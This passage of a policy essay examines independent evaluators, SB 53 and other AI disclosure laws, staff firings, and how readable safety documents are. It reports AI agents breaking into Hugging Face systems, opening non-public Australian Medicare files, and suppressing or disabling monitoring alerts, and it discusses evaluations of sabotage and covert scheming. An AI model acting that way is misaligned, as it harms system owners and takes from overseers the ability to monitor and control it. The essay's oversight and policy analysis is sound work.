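Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this danger are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor who only checks those claims will miss a lot. She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses, find ways to test them and publish the results. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could decide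 for themselves what the evidence meant.

Anthropic's risk labels, "very low" and "low", support Cotra's point about vagueness. Some other company claims are more precise. For example, an outsider with the right access could check the refusal rate OpenAI reported for Astra. But that figure concerns misuse, and Cotra's complaint is about loss of control.

Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evidence. Companies could learn which safety measures work for their competitors, which is legally and socially difficult in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development than company staff, could help set standards. Outsiders could tell which evaluators were competent and willing to criticise.

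The last benefit matters most to people who will never read the evidence themselves. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious hidden problem. A strict evaluator misses it one time in ten, a friendly evaluator misses it nine times in ten, and neither raises false alarms. A clean verdict from the strict evaluator lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to 2.4%, but one from the friendly evaluator lowers it only to about 18%. If readers can't tell which kind of evaluator gave the verdict and consider both equally likely, the chance is 11%. It rises to about 18% if every developer with a problem picks a friendly evaluator. Published evidence would let specialists identify the friendly evaluators and warn everyone else.

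A verdict can also leave out the most useful part of a review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. A reader who heard only that METR agreed would have had a higher opinion of the report than METR had.

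The case for confidential access is that developers can't safely publish some of the evidence. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues, evaluators can still study that evidence in private and tell the public their conclusions.

In March, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and commented on all five redactions (METR 2026). It mostly accepted Anthropic's reasons for them. It said that revealing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one passage. This review is close to the independent certificate that would make redactions easier to trust.

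Cotra accepts some secrecy too. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but left out its code and the instructions it gave its AI tools. She and Anthropic therefore agree more than it might seem, since evaluators often need confidential access to find the evidence she wants published. Once they have access, the better default is to publish the evidence and justify each omission. The sabotage report suggests this can work with few omissions, although it is a favourable example because Anthropic wrote it for the public.

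### What the developers promised and signed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access. The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff, and could publish its findings. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

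On October 15, Anthropic announced its first team of outside evaluators with employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they can't see customer data, privileged communications with lawyers or, in most cases, the models' architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

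Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know which tier a result came from, because "independently evaluated" can mean very different things even at one company.

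OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each will do. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI and METR had agreed only provisionally on a second project, a further test of monitoring.

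Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives enough detail to compare its terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Broadly the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to what the agreed assessment needs |
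| Publication | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports on agreed subjects |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Can the evaluator discuss the redactions? | Yes | Yes |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the project, which is less than an employee's access. Evaluators who can examine only agreed subjects may also miss a danger that nobody thought to include. However, OpenAI describes this as a first phase and has brought in four organisations with different expertise, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

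Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strong if the evaluator can publicly challenge each redaction, because the challenges would discourage the developer from hiding too much. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made a better objection when she said that redactions would be a political and commercial question instead of a technical one. Even narrow categories leave room for this, because almost any fact about how a developer trains its models could count as commercially sensitive.

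### Money, numbers and friendship

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. In the announcement, Anthropic said it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it would benefit if they trusted AI more.

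Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that they should have no significant commercial ties to it and receive no payment that depends on the result. A partnership as large as Accenture's may not be able to meet those conditions.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is evidence of independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a developer still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

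There are also very few evaluators for the size of the companies they examine. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

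An inspection team can have fewer than six people. American regulators, for example, station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, and its inspectors have legal powers and the support of a federal agency. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which six people could not provide. A small team can still do valuable work if it chooses its own subjects and tells readers what it didn't examine.

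Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff may also come to like them. Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, making them wait before they take a job with the developer, and having colleagues who are not embedded review their findings. Anthropic's terms seem to make that review harder. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes some of the people best placed to notice if the team has become too friendly with the company.

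### Staff as a second channel

Employees see far more than visiting evaluators do and don't need an invitation, but they can lose their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

In its first statement, on October 1, OpenAI said three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and said it had punished them for being outspoken (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

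The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives more of their side. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. He says a manager told him the company was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He says that "talking to METR was my job", and he believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

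OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

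Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't shown the public what the three did, and the researchers can't prove why it acted. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise a legitimate concern and also break a rule about confidential information. One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

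Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with outsiders are safe, so the cautious choice is to say nothing.

Victims and governments, as well as AI companies, can tell the public about safety incidents. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on its systems. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) is therefore only partly right to argue that the dismissals show that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But a company has much more control over disclosure when an incident has no outside victim, and staff may then be the only other people who know about it.

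California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not punish staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

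The protection depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law may not help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for his contact with METR. It might help him if he was dismissed for warning his managers about monitoring, but he would have to show that he had good reason to believe the danger was specific and catastrophic.

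In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would offer broader protection, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people, including contractors, who report dangers or violations of federal law involving AI to regulators, Congress or their own managers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

Evaluators benefit when staff feel able to talk, because conversations can reveal problems that no document records. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

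## What disclosure laws require and what regulators learn from them

Evaluators need a developer's permission, and employees who speak up can lose their jobs. But a government can require a developer to hand over information and fine it for refusing. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American AI safety law of this kind. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

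SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer, explains that companies design their own safety practices under this approach because they have most of the technical expertise. They disclose the evidence for those practices, and government bodies check their claims. The study isn't a detached assessment, because Singer also worked on the California report, and other contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives companies' filings.

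### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers also face the evidence dilemma that Song and colleagues described, between acting too early and waiting too long. If they act too early, they may commit the state to methods that soon go out of date. Ziosi and her co-authors see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because it should produce evidence lawmakers can use when considering stricter rules.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and that it would cause 100 units of harm if nobody acted. A strict rule would prevent that harm but cause 10 units of its own, whether or not the danger was real. The expected harm is 10 units if regulators adopt the rule now and 20 if they do nothing.

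A reporting law is a third option. Suppose it costs 1 unit, and that if the danger is real and the reports reveal it, lawmakers adopt the strict rule after a year, by which time the danger has caused 15 units of harm. If the reports always reveal a real danger, the expected cost is 6. If they reveal it half the time, the expected cost is 13.5, which is better than doing nothing but worse than adopting the strict rule at once. Waiting for the reports is better than adopting the strict rule at once only if they reveal a real danger more than about 73% of the time. A weak reporting law can therefore be worth having without being a good reason to postpone stricter rules.

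*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supports SB 53 for being limited and argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a reasonable goal, but it depends on the state finding out about the demonstrated risks.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

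A company can usually work out in advance whether it will cross a computing threshold, which makes the rule easy to apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that developers can stay just below the threshold, and that cheap additional training can give a model new abilities. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

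The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Job losses, however large, don't count, and neither does a fall in the value of a company's shares. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also wanted the law to cover disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm.

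| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | The public | Reviewed at least once a year, with major changes published and justified within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models (large developers) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
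| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks inside the company, including the risk that models get around oversight. The company must follow the framework once it is published.

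Every frontier developer's transparency report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains this information.

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These descriptions are close to the labelled redactions that would help readers judge an omission. If a state investigator later doubts a redaction, they can look for the original.

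SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its disclosure duties or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

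For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. In the earlier example of a company that would lose $100 million by publishing a bad result, a single maximum fine would not change the company's decision even if it was certain to get caught, though bad publicity or a larger lawsuit might.

### Which incidents count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

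- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

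Only deception can count as a reportable incident before anyone has suffered serious harm. That leaves out most near misses, which are among the most useful incidents to study because they reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it.

The Hugging Face break-in was the law's first big test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In a legal analysis, LawAI likewise concludes that the categories requiring physical or catastrophic harm did not apply. LawAI thinks the attack may have met parts of the definition of deception but doubts that it met the whole definition.

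The public still learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it on July 16. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible (KQED). If the agents had broken into a company that didn't notice, or that chose not to disclose it, SB 53 would probably not have required anyone to tell the state.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but in August asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This change would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but it might not be enough, because an attack that injured nobody would still fall outside most of the definition.

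*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have kept his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The first year's results

By December 2026, the public could read developers' frameworks and transparency reports but had no official count of incident reports. The reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to file a report confidentially but doesn't give the number of filings. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual summaries of the incidents that don't name the companies.

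Even that summary may be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, it could be that none occurred, that developers failed to report them, or that they all fell below the threshold. Adding the number of reports the office received and rejected would help readers tell these explanations apart without revealing any secrets.

OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to SB 53's definition of deception than the Hugging Face attack does, though to meet it, the behavior would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report about it, the public could not get a copy from the state.

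Published frameworks at least let outsiders check whether companies follow their own rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with High hacking ability (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could allege a violation of the law rather than just a broken promise. The dispute also shows why vague frameworks are a problem, since a company that writes its own rules has an advantage in arguing about what they mean.

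California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has learned more by investigating than the incident rules required OpenAI to report. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena's questions concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks across the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When Bonta sued in November, his office said it still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

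The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident. The state seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)), which could matter far more than the fines. These are still allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

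### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have copied SB 53's general approach while changing some of its weaker parts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A faster report is more useful in an emergency but will usually contain less information, so regulators will also need to ask for updates.

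Illinois went further on verification. Its SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), with annual audits from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor to send the attorney general a summary of its report (CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025)). The legislature dropped these requirements before passing the bill. Wiener has predicted that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

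The European Union's AI Act has the lowest computing threshold and the largest fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and answers. It issued its first binding requests for information in August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect.

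A company that ignores such a request, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could be as much as $300 million. The power to ask questions also lets a regulator follow up on something that nobody thought of when the law was written, which fixed reporting duties don't allow. However, the answers go to the Commission in confidence, so the public benefits only if the Commission acts on them or publishes its findings.

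### The secret federal review

California's SB 53 gives documents to the public but doesn't give the state access to models. The US government gets early access to models through its own review, but keeps the review's framework secret.

In principle, the federal system can produce more valuable information than California's transparency reports, because federal officials can learn of a danger while there is still time to delay the model's release. California's reports can arrive on the day the model comes out. But nobody outside the government can check whether federal officials apply the same standards to every company.

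A group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for designing the review. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes that participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create new licensing requirements by itself. Companies may still find it hard to refuse. While officials were developing the framework, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days with an export control order, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations have approved access under the system, and the government hasn't published its criteria for choosing them.

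De Mooy accepts that some secrecy is necessary. She points out that the government has long published technical limits in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the review's maximum length, and annual figures on how many models it examined and what it decided. The administration seems to have done the opposite, reportedly telling the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

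### Three gaps between disclosure and safety

Shen and colleagues studied laws on training data, so their evidence doesn't directly show that safety laws fail. But the three gaps they found, in specification, enforcement and impact, are also useful for examining SB 53.

Shen and colleagues distinguish between describing data and giving people access to it, and the same distinction applies to safety reports. A summary statement that a model did not reach a threshold is a description. To judge whether the test was any good, an evaluator needs access to the questions, the harness and some of the model's answers.

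SB 53 became less specific as it moved through the legislature. The earlier draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" testing. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could probably satisfy the law with a framework like the ones that Stelling and colleagues scored poorly.

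Enforcement is also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Shen and colleagues explain why verification is difficult even with good technical tools. Researchers can sometimes test whether a model was trained on a dataset the developer names, but it is much harder to show that the developer has named every dataset. Similarly, an evaluator can repeat a safety test that a company reports, but can't tell from the report whether the company ran other tests and left them out.

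Outsiders can check a company's safety claims, unlike its claims about training data, by testing the released model themselves. If a company says its model refuses to help with weapons, anyone with access can look for a way around the refusal. Outsiders can't test the company's internal use of its models, which is where the Hugging Face attack began and which SB 53 keeps confidential.

The impact gap, between disclosure and any change in what companies do, is the hardest to measure. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack, not to anything it had to file under SB 53. Several developers had also published safety frameworks before the law required them, so having a framework isn't evidence that the law worked. Better evidence would be a company that fixed a problem because it had to report it, or a regulator who intervened because of a confidential summary.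 Either may have happened in 2026 without the public learning of it, because of the law's confidentiality rules.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Lawmakers can't close these gaps simply by demanding more information, because American law protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets the government had promised to keep. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients to the state and allowed the state to publish them. The court found that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. A state that tried to publish an AI developer's training methods could face the same objection.

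Confidential reporting avoids much of this problem, which helps explain why SB 53 sends so much information only to the state.

The First Amendment also limits disclosure laws, because it restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, but much more sceptical of laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

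The First Amendment can limit the risk reports a state may require. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an order blocking this requirement while the case continued. It found that the state was probably violating the First Amendment by making businesses give opinions on what might harm children, even though the reports would have gone only to the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the same court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

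Both rulings were preliminary and concerned online speech, so they don't decide the fate of SB 53. A company's test results and the names of its evaluators look like facts about a product, but its view of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like an opinion on a disputed subject. A developer could use *NetChoice* to argue that the state can't demand that opinion. The state could answer that it is regulating the safety of a product that might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, not deciding which ideas people may see.

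SB 53's vagueness may help it in court. Developers choose their own thresholds and use their own words, so the state isn't forcing them to adopt its view of AI risk. A law with stricter standards would probably inform readers better but might be easier to challenge. Lawmakers could reduce that legal risk by asking for specific facts, such as the number of tests, the scores, the active safeguards and any incidents. Readers often need those facts more than the company's opinion.

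### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September 10, at least 72 days after the agent opened the files.

A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't close the security hole, work out whose information the agent saw or decide whether to warn those people. Australian officials may have had the legal power and expertise to do all of this, but they didn't know about the intrusion for more than ten weeks.

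American reporting deadlines would have helped only partly. The government learned of the intrusion 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have shortened that delay regardless. California's 15-day deadline would have done so only if OpenAI found out before August 26. The intrusion probably wouldn't have counted as an incident under California's law, SB 53, anyway, since there is no sign that it caused death, injury or enormous damage. SB 53 also has no provision for passing reports to foreign governments.

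A more useful rule would require developers to notify the owner of any computer system their AI agents enter without permission, regardless of the damage or the owner's location. The owner could then act at once instead of waiting for a regulator in another country to notify them. Many privacy laws already require a company to notify customers when it loses their data.

Even that rule would not have helped between June and August, because a developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still tell the victim months after the intrusion. To prevent this, a law would also have to set a standard for monitoring and let outsiders test whether the monitoring works.

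## How well non-experts understand what they are told

Disclosure laws can't make people read the documents that developers are required to publish. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure usually fails for this reason. Most people don't read the papers that come with loans, medical treatment and online contracts, and those who do often misunderstand them or ignore them when making a decision. A two-page form may be reasonable by itself, but nobody has time to read every form that lawmakers require.

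Defenders of disclosure reply that ordinary people don't need to read the documents, because journalists, analysts and advocates read them and pass on what matters. This happens with AI. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the first post on a new frontier model is traditionally a reading of its system card. That card ran to 319 pages, and he passed quickly over the parts that had changed little from Anthropic's earlier cards. Few voters have read OpenAI's safety framework, but the Midas Project knew it well enough to accuse the company of breaking it.

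Suppose 1,000 people could use the information in a developer's report. If 20% find the report, 20% of those read it, half of the readers understand it and half of those change their minds, the report changes 10 people's minds. Now suppose a journalist summarises the report and 300 of the 1,000 read the article. With the same rates of understanding and changing their minds, 75 people change their minds.

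The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is good, but it depends on the journalist understanding the report and her readers understanding her article. If she misreads the report, her article can mislead 75 people. TNW made such a mistake when it compared two models' scores from different harnesses.

### Finding and reading a document

Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement on their websites about how they use AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the sites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found statements for 101. Some of the other 72 may have published one under an unusual title or on an obscure page, where a citizen would be unlikely to find it either.

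Frontier developers usually publish a system card when they launch a model, but smaller developers often publish nothing. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, a description of a model's uses, performance and risks.

A typical model card is very short, but a system card can be as long as a book. The last two rows of this table describe Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

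| Document | Length in words | Reading time at 240 words a minute | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card on Hugging Face (median) | 238 | 1 minute | Not measured |
| Australian agency's AI statement (median) | 498 | 2 minutes | 14.2 |
| Popular mobile app's privacy policy (median) | 4,379 | 18 minutes | 14.1 |
| Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | Roughly 60,000 | Over 4 hours | Not measured |
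| Executive summary of that card | About 1,400 | 6 minutes | About 17, for one paragraph |

The reading grade comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses average sentence length and syllables per word to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. A grade of 14 corresponds to about two years of college. Anthropic's grade of 17 is for the paragraph on catastrophic risk, the one that most concerns the public. One paragraph is a small sample, but it suggests that even the six-minute version is hard for most adults to read.

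Shorter documents are not necessarily easier to read. The Australian statements are about a ninth as long as the privacy policies but just as difficult. The government had told agencies to use clear, plain language, so Pan and colleagues checked the statements against its own style guide. None of the 101 statements passed the test for simple wording, and only 5% avoided or explained jargon. The wording test was strict, since it counted "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic. GPT-5 marked the statements, and a human expert checked only ten of them. Even with these limitations, the results clearly show that the government's instruction had little effect.

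The agencies also seem to have written for the people who check compliance. Every statement mentioned the rules the agency followed, in about eight separate passages on average, but only 41% explained what the agency meant by AI. A citizen reading such a statement could learn more about government policy than about the software that handles her application.

A good readability score doesn't guarantee that people will understand a document, because the score depends only on the length of words and sentences. In its September card, Anthropic wrote, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". The full sentence scores at about grade 8, a level a fourteen-year-old could read, but readers can't tell from it whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000.

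### What people already know

People interpret what they read about AI using what they already believe about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It asked them how language models such as ChatGPT work and rewarded correct answers. The choices were prediction, a predefined set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates how the human brain works. Only 24% of the 3,304 people in the control group chose prediction, the correct answer.

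Random guessing among the three answers would have produced a score of about 33%. A lower score suggests that many people had a mistaken idea of AI rather than none. However, the answer about the brain is more reasonable than it sounds, because language models use networks loosely inspired by the brain.

People can also use a technology sensibly without knowing how it works, as most drivers do. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found much better practical knowledge. About 74% agreed that an AI system might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% said they had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 18% believed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, although 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

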